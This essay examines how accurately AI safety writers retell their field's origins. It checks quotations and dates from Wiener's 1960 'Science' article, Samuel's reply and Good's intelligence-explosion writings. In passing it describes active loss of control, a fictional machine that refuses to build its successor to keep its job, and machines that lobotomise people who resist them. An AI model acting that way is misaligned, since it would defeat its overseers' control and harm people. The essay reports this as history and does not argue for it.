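# How Reliable Are the AI Safety Community's Stories About Its Own Origins?

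## The usual story of AI safety's origins and how to test it

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users really want, which nobody yet knows how to solve in general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes a small failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

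People who work on AI safety often tell an origin story in which famous scientists saw the danger decades ago. It matters which parts of this story are true, because people use it in arguments. A fear that Alan Turing shared is harder to dismiss as a passing fashion, and if biologists once met and agreed on rules for a dangerous technology, perhaps AI researchers can do the same.

### The story

The usual story begins in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over people. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that we should expect machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might learn too late when to turn a machine off. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than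 any human designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one.

Meanwhile, a small group had met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to launch the field of artificial intelligence, which took no notice of the warnings. Only novelists and futurists took up the subject until about 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Mainstream researchers came to share the concern at conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

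Wiener's subject was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one. A thermostat does this, and so does a person reaching for a glass. Cybernetics overlapped with early AI, but the two fields had different members and methods.

### Who tells it

The early part of the story draws heavily on *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted to the forum LessWrong while running the Singularity Institute. It starts with Butler and ends with a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Each entry gives a year and a label for the idea, and most quote the author. Muehlhauser included only ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe that he judged new and significant. This rule excluded Turing's 1950 paper, which he classed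 as being about whether machine intelligence was possible, but allowed fiction, including a 1977 novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death.

He called the list incomplete, and it does omit Wiener. It also puts Good's intelligence explosion under 1959, not 1965. So an insider's list differs from the usual story on two of the story's four early names.

Muehlhauser also drew a different lesson, denying that a "Few Great Men" had thought of everything at once. In his account, the ideas changed as they passed from one mind to another. When the forum member Wei Dai doubted that such history could help anyone decide what to do, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, answered that it could reduce "hero worship" and help people estimate how often thinkers reach the same conclusions independently. These two remarks are in tension, because later thinkers who got the ideas from earlier ones did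 not reach them independently. A list of dates is not enough to tell whether the ideas were passed on or reached independently.

Another commenter complained that the list was cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics, and Muehlhauser asked for critics from before 1993. One such critic was Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program learned to beat him. The newsletter Pessimists Archive, which is itself sceptical of AI fears, quotes his reply to Wiener, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own.

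The timeline's labels also need some care. Muehlhauser files a 1947 story by Jack Williamson under "perverse instantiation" and the 1977 worm novel under "the treacherous turn", but Bostrom coined both phrases decades later. A reader who skims the labels will see what looks like a complete modern research agenda with old dates.

A popular source for the later part of the story is Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's survival. Its pages on AI begin at Dartmouth, with the founders embarking on a "grand project". In Ord's account, the field then becomes less ambitious for some decades, until deep learning, the training of large neural networks, revives the original goal. He calls the Puerto Rico conference "a watershed moment" and says that the organisers of the 2017 meeting chose Asilomar to echo the 1975 meeting there. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*,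 the shortened version of the chapter that Nautilus published in 2020, keeps Dartmouth but omits both conferences, which are the hopeful end of the story.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, makes a stronger charge in *Human Compatible* (2019) than Ord, who does not accuse the founders of ignoring a danger. Russell writes that the field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI but gave "little or no consideration" to what would happen if it succeeded. Even in 2010, he says, the people who worried were "mostly outsiders".

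By 2025 a version of the story had reached the official literature. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has one sentence on the subject, which lists Turing, Good and Wiener as AI pioneers who "expressed concerns about loss of control". Two paragraphs later, the report distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. The earlier sentence does not apply this distinction to the three men, so someone who read only that sentence would not suspect that they may have had no worry in common.

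Other writers date the field's origin much later. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and leaves out Turing and Wiener. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) includes the pioneers but classes nearly everything before 2000 as speculation, and dates rigorous work from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. These accounts can agree on every fact and still differ about what should count as a beginning. Checking sources won't resolve that disagreement, though it can resolve many others.

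### Originals and retellings

A primary source is the original text, recording or other record made by the people involved, either at the time or later in their own words. A secondary account is a later book, article, post or web page that reports what primary sources contain. Turing's 1951 text is primary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which uses a line from it as an epigraph, is secondary, and so is the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which quotes the same line to support its argument.

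Secondary accounts contain small errors even in quotations. In that essay, Turing writes of what would follow once the machine thinking method "had started", but Muehlhauser's timeline gives the words as "has started". The difference is unimportant, but at most one version can be what Turing wrote, and comparing retellings will not show which.

The same book can be a primary source for one claim and a secondary source for another. Ord was in Puerto Rico in 2015, so he is a witness to what people argued about there, but both he and Russell depend on other people's accounts of 1956.

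### What a sentence about a warning claims

Most of the usual story consists of sentences of the form "X warned of Y in year Z". Each one makes several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

*The history of digital ethics* (2025) contains a short example of the usual story: "Norbert Wiener had warned of AI even before the term was coined." It cites two quotations from Wiener as evidence, one from his book *Cybernetics* (1948) and one from 1950. The table shows seven checks applied to that sentence.

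| Check | What to ask | The Wiener sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Do the author's words match the report of them? | "AI" is the later writer's word. The 1948 passage concerns "artificial machines" with great potential "for good and for evil". |
| Date | When did the author write it, say it aloud and publish it? | 1948 and 1950. The Dartmouth organisers introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, so "before" is right. |
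| Context | What was the passage about, and who was it for? | In the 1950 passage the threat comes from people, who may use machines to tighten their control over everyone else. |
| The author's own view | Did the author believe it, or was he supposing, joking or reporting someone else? | In 1948 Wiener speaks for himself. In 1950 he describes something that may happen, without forecasting that it will. |
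| Priority | Did anyone say it earlier? | "Even before" makes Wiener early. It does not make him first, and Butler wrote 85 years before *Cybernetics*. |
| Influence | Did later workers take the idea from this text? | The sentence contains no such claim, though readers of a history may well assume one. |
| Typicality | Did the author's colleagues think the same? | The two quotations cannot show this. It takes evidence from other people in the field. |

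Some works have two dates, one for the talk and one for publication. Wiener's 1960 article began as a speech in late 1959. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first modern computers, lectured in 1948 on machines that build other machines, and the lecture was published in 1951. Someone telling the story can honestly give either year, as long as nobody uses the gap between them to decide who came first.

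Claims about who came first are the easiest to refute, because one older text is enough. People also tend to add them when they retell a story. Muehlhauser only put Butler's essay at the top of a timeline that he described as incomplete, but *History of AI risk thought*, a community wiki page that summarises Muehlhauser's work, credits the essay with the "first registered thoughts" on the danger.

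The choice of verb also affects what a retelling claims about Turing's views. The essay on the problem of control says he "noted" that we may lose control, which presents the possibility as a fact he had observed. "Suggested" would be a weaker claim, and "warned" would add that he thought the prospect bad and wanted people to act. His text may or may not support any of these.

### Precursors and lineages

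Influence causes the most trouble because it is easy to assume. A precursor is an earlier author who said something similar, whether or not later researchers had read that author. A lineage is a chain of influence, in which later researchers took an idea from earlier ones, directly or through others. Comparing two texts is enough to establish a precursor, but establishing a lineage also requires evidence that the idea passed from one to the other, such as a citation, a letter, a borrowed term, or a memoir in which someone recalls reading the earlier work.

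Some lines of influence are well documented. Wiener began his 1959 speech with Butler's prediction, so he knew of it. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz used Good's term "ultraintelligent machine". Burden and colleagues find that Vinge's 1993 essay draws heavily on Good.

Other accounts claim influence without showing how it happened. Muehlhauser listed von Neumann's 1948 and 1949 lectures as a "precursor idea" to the intelligence explosion, which is a claim about resemblance. On the wiki page, this became a suggestion that Good based his work on von Neumann's. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a chapter of an online course book, places Wiener and Good in one of three "lineages" and calls Good's explosion the "direct ancestor" of today's idea of self-improving AI. Burden and colleagues credit twentieth-century speculations with "a profound influence" on later thinkers. Critics make similar claims.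 Pessimists Archive says Wiener's concerns "no doubt influenced" those of his successors, but offers no evidence that any of them had read him.

Resemblance is weak evidence of influence because the ideas are easy to reach. Anyone who imagines a machine that can design machines is a step or two from Good's intelligence explosion. This complicates Muehlhauser's hope of counting independent discoveries. Ten people arriving at the same fear separately would suggest that the reasoning comes naturally, though not that the fear is justified. But if nine of them had read the tenth, they would count as one discovery that persuaded nine other people.

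### Verdicts

Once the checks are done, a claim can receive one of five verdicts.

- Accurate: the wording, date and sense agree with the primary source.
- Accurate but incomplete: nothing in the claim is wrong, but it leaves out something that would change a reader's conclusion. Good's line about the last invention humanity need ever make reads differently without its closing condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".
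- Misdated or misattributed: someone did say it, but at another time, or it was someone else. Burden and colleagues credit Good's 1965 paper with the first statement of the intelligence explosion. If Muehlhauser's 1959 quotation is sound, they are six years late.
- Unsupported: nobody has produced adequate evidence, though the claim may be true. The "no doubt" about Wiener's influence belongs here until someone finds a route.
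- False: the evidence contradicts the claim. Pessimists Archive presents "Cybernetics" as Wiener's name for artificial intelligence, and it was not.

The difference between an unsupported claim and a false one matters most when the claim is that people didn't discuss something, such as the charge that the Dartmouth generation ignored the danger. Failing to find a worried founder proves little if nobody has searched the letters and transcripts. One clearly worried founder would disprove the claim that they all ignored it, but not the weaker claim that most of them did.

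Each claim should also be tested at the strength its teller gave it. Omitting Wiener does not make Muehlhauser's list wrong, because Muehlhauser never said that it was complete. "Expressed concerns" needs less evidence than "warned", and "warned" needs less than "was the first to warn". Corrections should be tested in the same way, including those by people who think the fear of AI is foolish.

On this scale, the sentence about Wiener is accurate but incomplete. He wrote about the dangers of advanced machines before the term "AI" existed. But in the 1950 passage the machines are "helpless by themselves", and the danger comes from their owners. Someone who read the sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* would probably picture machines escaping human control, which is nearly the opposite of what that passage describes.

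## Checking wording and context: Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning

AI researchers often quote one long sentence from the last page of Wiener's four-page article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The article was adapted from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959 and appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960. The table gives the whole sentence, in order.

| Wiener's words | What they contribute |
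|---|---|
| "If we use, to achieve our purposes, a mechanical agency" | The machine is a tool that people have chosen to use. |
| "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it," | The warning covers only machines that people cannot easily correct. |
| "because the action is so fast and irrevocable" | The obstacle is speed. |
| "that we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete," | People lack information, which is different from lacking power. |
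| "then we had better be quite sure" | The advice is for the user. |
| "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" | The purpose comes from people, and they can get it wrong. |
| "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." | A wrong purpose can look like the right one. |

Primary sources contain slips too. On his first page, Wiener says his book *Cybernetics* appeared some 13 years earlier, which would be 1946 or 1947, but it was published in 1948.

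### Later versions of the sentence

Several papers copy the sentence correctly, among them *Governing AI Agents* (2025), *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) and *The Virtuous Machine* (2018).

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a technical paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, opens with a shortened version of the quotation. It changes "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively" and replaces the whole explanation about speed and data with three dots. It also ends the quotation at "really desire" with a full stop, although Wiener's sentence continues.

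The change of adverb does no harm. Wiener writes of "effective control" elsewhere in the article, and by "efficiently" he evidently meant interference that works. The cuts do more harm. Without the explanation, readers have to guess why people can't interfere, and many will guess that the machine resists them. They also lose the phrase "colorful imitation", which explains why it is hard to be "quite sure".

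*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, quotes nearly the whole sentence but leaves out "efficiently", so that people "cannot interfere". This changes the meaning, because Wiener's warning also covers machines that people can correct, but too slowly or clumsily to help. The paper cites page 88, but the *Science* article runs from page 1355 to 1358, so the quotation may well come from a reprint.

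*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) has the most misleading version, although it gets every word right. It adds labels in square brackets, calling the first half of the sentence "the control problem" and the second half "the value-alignment problem". The second label is fair, but the first is misleading because the paper takes the term from Nick Bostrom and holds that the problem arises only with a superintelligent system. The rest of Wiener's article makes clear that he had no such system in mind.

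### The argument

Wiener begins by disputing the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who hold this opinion conclude that they can always step in and change what a machine is doing, so they dismiss the danger. Wiener answers that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener concedes that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine works faster than people can think, so they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished. He compares this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react.

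Wiener's evidence is a program that learns to play checkers. A simple program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom to move, and picks the move with the best total. It always plays in the same style, so a trick that beats it once will probably beat it again. A learning program also reviews the record of past games between matches and changes the weights to fit the games that ended in a win, so the old trick may fail. Wiener says that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the program can beat the person who wrote it, and concludes that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

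The checkers example supports only a smaller claim, that programmers cannot always foresee what their own learning program will do. It doesn't show that they would be unable to stop the program, since the programmer who lost to it could have switched it off at any point.

Wiener also thinks armed forces will probably use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from experience, because enough real wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to define what counts as winning. If that definition differs from what the country really wants, a machine that follows the rules and plays well may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the country's survival.

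Wiener's next example is slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and subservient, but Wiener thinks nobody can be completely both intelligent and subservient. He imagines clever Greek slaves running the lives of their duller Roman masters. He says that as machines improve, the dominance of machines that Samuel Butler predicted comes nearer. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes another 1960 paper by Wiener, from the proceedings of a philosophy conference in New York, that makes much the same point about slaves.

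This is the only step that depends on machines becoming cleverer than their owners. Elsewhere Wiener says that machines can outperform people at tasks "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". Directly after the passage on slaves, he rates the brain as far better than any machine in "the higher areas of logic". He pictured thinking as a series of levels. At the lowest level a player follows a fixed policy, at the next the player improves the policy through experience, and higher up the player judges which past experience is still relevant. Engineers had mastered the lowest level and were starting on the next. Wiener saw no fixed limit to how far machines could advance, but he expected people to stay ahead at some higher level "for a long time at least".

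Wiener argues that a working off switch doesn't help an operator who lacks the information to know when to use it. He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand up because he gets no sense of where his limbs are.

Wiener's everyday example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. A huge inventory of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is slow by a computer's standards and leaves plenty of time to reach a switch. So when Wiener calls a machine's action "so fast", he must mean fast compared with how quickly people learn what it is doing.

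Wiener adds some fairy tales in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Immediately before the famous sentence, Wiener gives the general rule that when two very different agencies work together, and one has not fully explained its purpose to the other, the results will be bad.

Later in the article, Wiener says that the same trouble arises whenever a fast process and a slow one have to work together, whichever of them is the machine. His last example is science itself, where 50 years are like a day and no individual scientist can see where the work is going. He closes by attacking the "naive assumption" that the faster people use new powers, the better. The article is therefore about more than AI, but readers can't tell that from the one sentence alone.

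### Checkers and chess in 1959

Arthur Samuel wrote the checkers program at IBM. Wiener names the program and cites Samuel's July 1959 paper in *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963. The *Science* article is sound on its main point, since the program did learn to beat Samuel. Wiener qualified this in a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he said that the program beat Samuel only "until he learned a little more about checkers".

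In the 1960 conference paper he went further, saying that experts already rated the checkers programs above a master up to the end game. This is hard to believe. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program's historic success was a single win in 1962, against a player named Robert Nealey, and people exaggerated even that. One win would hardly have been historic if the program had been outplaying masters two years earlier. Many researchers came to think of checkers as solved and largely ignored it for the next 25 years.

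Wiener also overstated how well machines played chess. In *Science* he credits them with "a fair amateur game" without naming any program. In the conference paper he says they can answer a master's moves with the textbook reply until some point in the middle game.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted that last remark as an example of the boasting he saw in AI research. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, looked it up. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus left out the next sentence, in which Wiener says that when the programs go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". The omission made Wiener look far more careless than he was.

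But the missing sentence does not make the claim true. Papert accepts that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program, gave a very grim account of machine chess in an article dated 1963, and called its level "mediocre". He also mentions a program that lost to a child in 1960, though he says its programmers had not finished debugging it. Part of his defence is that Wiener was not a leading figure in this kind of programming, which is a reason to trust Wiener's reports on it less.

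Wiener was more careful about the future. Some of his friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to endorse their prediction because he was not a chess expert. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years.

None of this weakens the main argument much. It requires only one real program whose author could not foresee what it would do, and Samuel had written one, so Wiener could have left chess out.

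### Wiener's earlier and later views

Much of his other writing on machines is about work. In *Cybernetics* he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that computers would devalue the brain. He wanted a society based on "human values other than buying and selling". In *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, Bynum follows the theme into *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Wiener published in 1950 and revised in 1954. In that book Wiener expected computers to run whole factories, with the risk that owners would grow rich while the workers they had laid off suffered. He met union leaders and managers to discuss what rules might prevent this. He also warned in the book against letting game-playing computers set military strategy, so the worry behind his 1960 war game was not new.

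Wiener had used Butler earlier to make a different point. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage from *Cybernetics* in which he calls the dominance of machines a "most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". His worry there is that machines, as "mechanical slaves", will undercut human workers, not that they will outwit their masters. Anyone who has to compete with slave labour, he says, must accept the conditions of slave labour. By 1960 he was using Butler and the slaves to describe machines that get the better of their owners. His references to Butler therefore express two different fears and aren't proof of a single lifelong one.

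His idea about purposes is older than the *Science* article. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new*, a reprint of the Pessimists Archive piece on Wiener, describes an essay he wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949. The editor rejected two drafts, then asked for the first again to combine it with the second, and Wiener declined. In the second draft he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

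The reprint also credits the 1949 essay with a sentence about winning "a nominal victory on points", probably by mistake. The sentence matches the war-game passage of 1960 almost word for word, but it has "will win" where *Science* printed "would win". *Norbert Wiener*, a web page of quotations, also has "will win" and cites *Time* magazine of 11 January 1960, two weeks after the lecture. Someone most likely confused a press report of the lecture with the essay. If so, a writer trying to show that fears of AI are old dated this one 11 years too early.

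Wiener was calmer in the period between the essay and the lecture. In a 1952 paper, which Samuel (1981) comments on in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener saw no reason why the age of the machine should not be one of great prosperity and culture, provided that people kept their place above their means of production. He thought machines were far simpler than the brain, and that any danger they posed was only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not the result of any "independent will and purpose" of their own.

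Samuel approved of this paper on the whole but called what came later "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He regretted that Wiener did not live to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

This story of a calm Wiener who grew obsessed leaves out the years before 1952. His 1949 essay ends with a choice between living humbly with machines and being "arrogant" and dying, which is more alarming than anything in the *Science* article. The calm 1952 paper also contains a milder form of the later warning. Wiener wrote there that a war machine with the wrong rules for victory would embody its makers' stupidity. He did change his opinion of the machines. In 1952 he thought they were severely limited, but by 1960 he had seen one learn. Samuel fairly objects that Wiener underestimated machines in 1952, when he mistook difficult tasks, such as storing and processing information,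 for impossible ones.

U.S. News & World Report published the interview on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before Wiener's death. Asked whether machines might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, it would be suicide, not assassination. He said the idea of robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He doubted that machines would learn more than people for a long time, "if ever", but was sure they would take many more jobs. He thought people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases.

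Wiener was as worried about nuclear war as before. He said that anyone who programs a computer to win should check that the criterion for winning "is what you really want and not a formalization of what you want". He suggested building systems that show what would happen if someone pushed the button, and above all when not to push it.

In today's terms, this is mostly a fear of passive loss of control. Only the slaves of 1960 suggest the active kind.

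### Samuel's refutation

*Science* published Samuel's reply to Wiener on 16 September 1960. Samuel was especially well qualified to respond, because Wiener's main evidence was Samuel's own program.

In the extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel replies that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's. Either the programmer specified them in advance, or they are "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also supplied. The machine can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed, so apart from occasional malfunctions, its output contains only what people put in. Anyone who denies this, he argues, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

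This argument is strong when applied to checkers. Samuel set the aim of winning and wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights. The resulting weights may have surprised him, but they followed from his rules, much as the answer to a long division follows from the rules of arithmetic. If that counts as originality, calculators are original too. The argument also implies that whoever instructed a machine is responsible for the harm it does. Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that some difficult problems should rightly be given to machines.

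Samuel was right that a machine has no will, and when he wrote that "a machine is not a genie", he found a real weakness in some of Wiener's examples. Wiener offers the genie from the *Arabian Nights* as a case of literal-minded magic, but that genie has sworn to destroy the fisherman who frees him. A genie with a grudge isn't literal-minded, and he has little in common with a bottle factory. Wiener's example of the clever slave has the same fault, because a slave has wishes of his own.

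Wiener's argument still works without the genie and the slave. The trouble with the war machine is that it does exactly what its programmers told it to do. Samuel comes close to admitting this when he refers to "subsidiary intentions". A programmer who supplies an aim and a learning rule has, in a sense, put in everything that follows from them, but he hasn't foreseen it all. The extracts also don't answer Wiener's points about speed and missing information, on which most of his case rests.

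By 1981 Samuel could also point out that computers had done a great deal of good and that no catastrophe had followed. This is evidence against any forecast of early disaster. It is weaker evidence against Wiener's famous sentence, which applies only to machines that people cannot correct in time, and for most of those years people could correct their computers. But this defence should make Wiener's admirers a little uneasy, because a warning with such a condition is consistent with almost any number of uneventful decades.

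Wiener's and Samuel's views were closer than the word "refutation" suggests. In 1952, Wiener denied that machines had a will of their own, eight years before Samuel did. In 1964, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that machines would not declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will".

### Did Wiener state the alignment problem, and was he first?

Wiener contrasted the purpose people put into a machine with the purpose they really desire, and this difference is plainly part of the alignment problem. His other late work matches the problem more closely. In *God and Golem, Inc*, he defines a learning system as one that adjusts itself to do better by some "criterion", and in the interview he warned that a formal criterion may differ from what its author wants. Researchers today also train AI systems to do better by a criterion, and they face the same risk that it differs from what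 they want.

*Large Language Model Alignment* requires both the "outer and inner objectives" of a system to match human values. The outer objective is the goal people specify, and the inner objective is the goal the system actually ends up with. Wiener leaves out the inner objective, writing as though a machine will pursue whatever purpose people put into it. But the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin would have failed even if its trainers had been quite sure what they wanted. Wiener also writes "we" throughout the sentence, as if everyone concerned wanted the same thing, although in 1950 he had worried about people who might use machines to control everyone else.

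Wiener's remedy has not lasted so well either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote his advice to be sure of the purpose, then propose a robot that starts out not knowing it. The robot shares the human's reward but has to learn what it is from the human's behaviour, so nobody has to write down the complete purpose in advance. They show that the human's best strategy often includes teaching the robot, not just doing the task well while it watches.

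The claim that Wiener stated the alignment problem is therefore accurate but incomplete. He stated it very well, but only the part about choosing the wrong goal.

The claim that Wiener was first is less accurate. *Large Language Model Alignment* says that he "initiated such a concern" in the *Science* article. If this means that nobody had raised it before 1960, it is false, because Wiener himself had done so in 1949, in the essay that *The New York Times* never printed. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline lists an even earlier candidate, Jack Williamson's 1947 story, under Bostrom's phrase for a machine that fulfils a goal in a way its makers would hate. Wiener also never presented the basic idea as new, since he took it from fairy tales.

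Wiener may still have been the first scientist to apply the idea to learning machines in a scientific journal, but even this narrower claim is unsupported until somebody searches the journals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues altered Wiener's words, but they were more careful about priority, correctly calling his article only "one of the earliest explanations" of the problem.

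## Checking dates and the author's own view: I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion

Most people date the idea of an intelligence explosion to 1965, when Good's chapter *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*. The argument takes only a few lines. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

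Good writes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. His premises provide only one round of improvement, but an explosion needs many rounds in quick succession, and improvements may become harder to find as the machines get better. At this point in the paper he considers only one obstacle, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answers that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

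### Following Good's references

Good explains in a footnote on the first page that the chapter is based on two talks, one at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The publisher's page for the chapter dates the volume to 1966, so the chapter could arguably be dated to any year from 1962 to 1966.

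The idea itself is older than all of these dates. In the sentence that contains the phrase "intelligence explosion", Good cites three of his earlier works: a 1951 book review, a 1959 IBM research report and a 1962 article.

The IBM report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is the most useful of the three. It is the text of a lecture that Good gave at an IBM research laboratory in New York State, which he dates to 17 December 1958. IBM printed it on 2 June 1959. On the last page of the text, Good says that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it "can be put to work designing an even better machine". At this point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He hadn't yet called it an "intelligence explosion", but the mechanism is the same.

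Luke Muehlhauser accurately quotes this passage under 1959 in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, omitting only the price. This confirms that Burden and colleagues date the idea six years late by crediting the 1965 chapter. History of Information's reference page, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, makes the same mistake. The famous wording, though, does date from 1965.

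Good did not claim that the idea "originates" with him. In 1965 he found it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", which implies that science fiction writers had already made it. In 1949, John von Neumann had also spoken of machines that could build more complex machines in an "explosive" way.

The 1962 article, "The social implications of artificial intelligence", appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited. James Barrat quotes a few lines of it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. Good expected intelligent machines to give useful political and economic advice, and thought they would need to, to make up for "the problems created by their own existence". They would cause overpopulation by curing disease, and unemployment by designing efficient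 low-grade robots. In these lines Good already describes machines designing other machines, but he doesn't mention a runaway growth in intelligence or human extinction.

The remaining source is Good's 1951 *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, which fills two pages of a statistics journal. Good cites it with "see for example" at the end of a sentence claiming that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, that an explosion would follow, and that people would be left behind. The citation is evidence that he thought the review bore on at least one of these claims, but it doesn't show which. If the review does describe an explosion, Good had the idea by the year in which Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control. Until someone quotes a passage from the review that describes the explosion, the 1951 date is unsupported, and the safest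 statement is that Good had described it by December 1958.

The review is also relevant to where Good got the idea. Barrat connects the idea with the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt created in 1957 and that Good evaluated for IBM. He thinks seeing a machine learn led Good to consider what might happen if a machine could make itself smarter. This is plausible, since Good described the explosion at the end of a lecture about perceptrons. But if he had already described it in 1951, the perceptron can't have been the inspiration.

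Barrat also gets the date wrong. He puts the IBM work in 1960 and the origin of the intelligence explosion concept two years later, but the IEEE Computer Society biography *Irving John (Jack) Good* puts the IBM work in 1958/59, and the lecture itself confirms this. The error led Barrat to misjudge Good's motive. He suggests that Good may have been thinking about the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy in the years before he created the concept. But Good gave the IBM lecture almost four years before the missile crisis, and he finished the first draft of the 1965 chapter seven months before Kennedy died.

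### Utopia or extermination

Most of the 1958 lecture is about brains and perceptrons, and Good was not very impressed with the theory of perceptrons at that point. He remarked that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was choosing a good name. Good discusses the intelligence explosion only in the last two paragraphs.

Good says there that people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. He says this will lead either "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the outcome "will depend on how the problem is handled by the machines". He then gives his remedy: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

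This is a plainer warning than anything in the introduction to the 1965 chapter. It also upsets the order of the usual story, in which Wiener warns in 1960 and Good follows in 1965. Good gave his lecture a year before the Chicago lecture that became Wiener's *Science* article. (Wiener's unpublished newspaper essay of 1949 is older than both.)

Wiener, however, feared that people would give a machine the wrong purpose without noticing, while Good wrote as though the aim of serving human beings needed no further explanation. Jack Williamson had already shown the difficulty with that aim in his 1947 story, in which machines ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" lobotomise anyone who resists their help.

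In the final paragraph of the lecture, Good suggested that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt". Even in 1958, then, he had a safety argument for building AI, though he did not consider that the same work might bring the explosion closer.

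### Why Good wanted the machine

The 1965 chapter opens with a much stronger argument for building it: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defends this a few pages later, saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat names the threats as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. These are reasonable guesses, but Good mentions none of them in the introduction or in his section on the machine's value.

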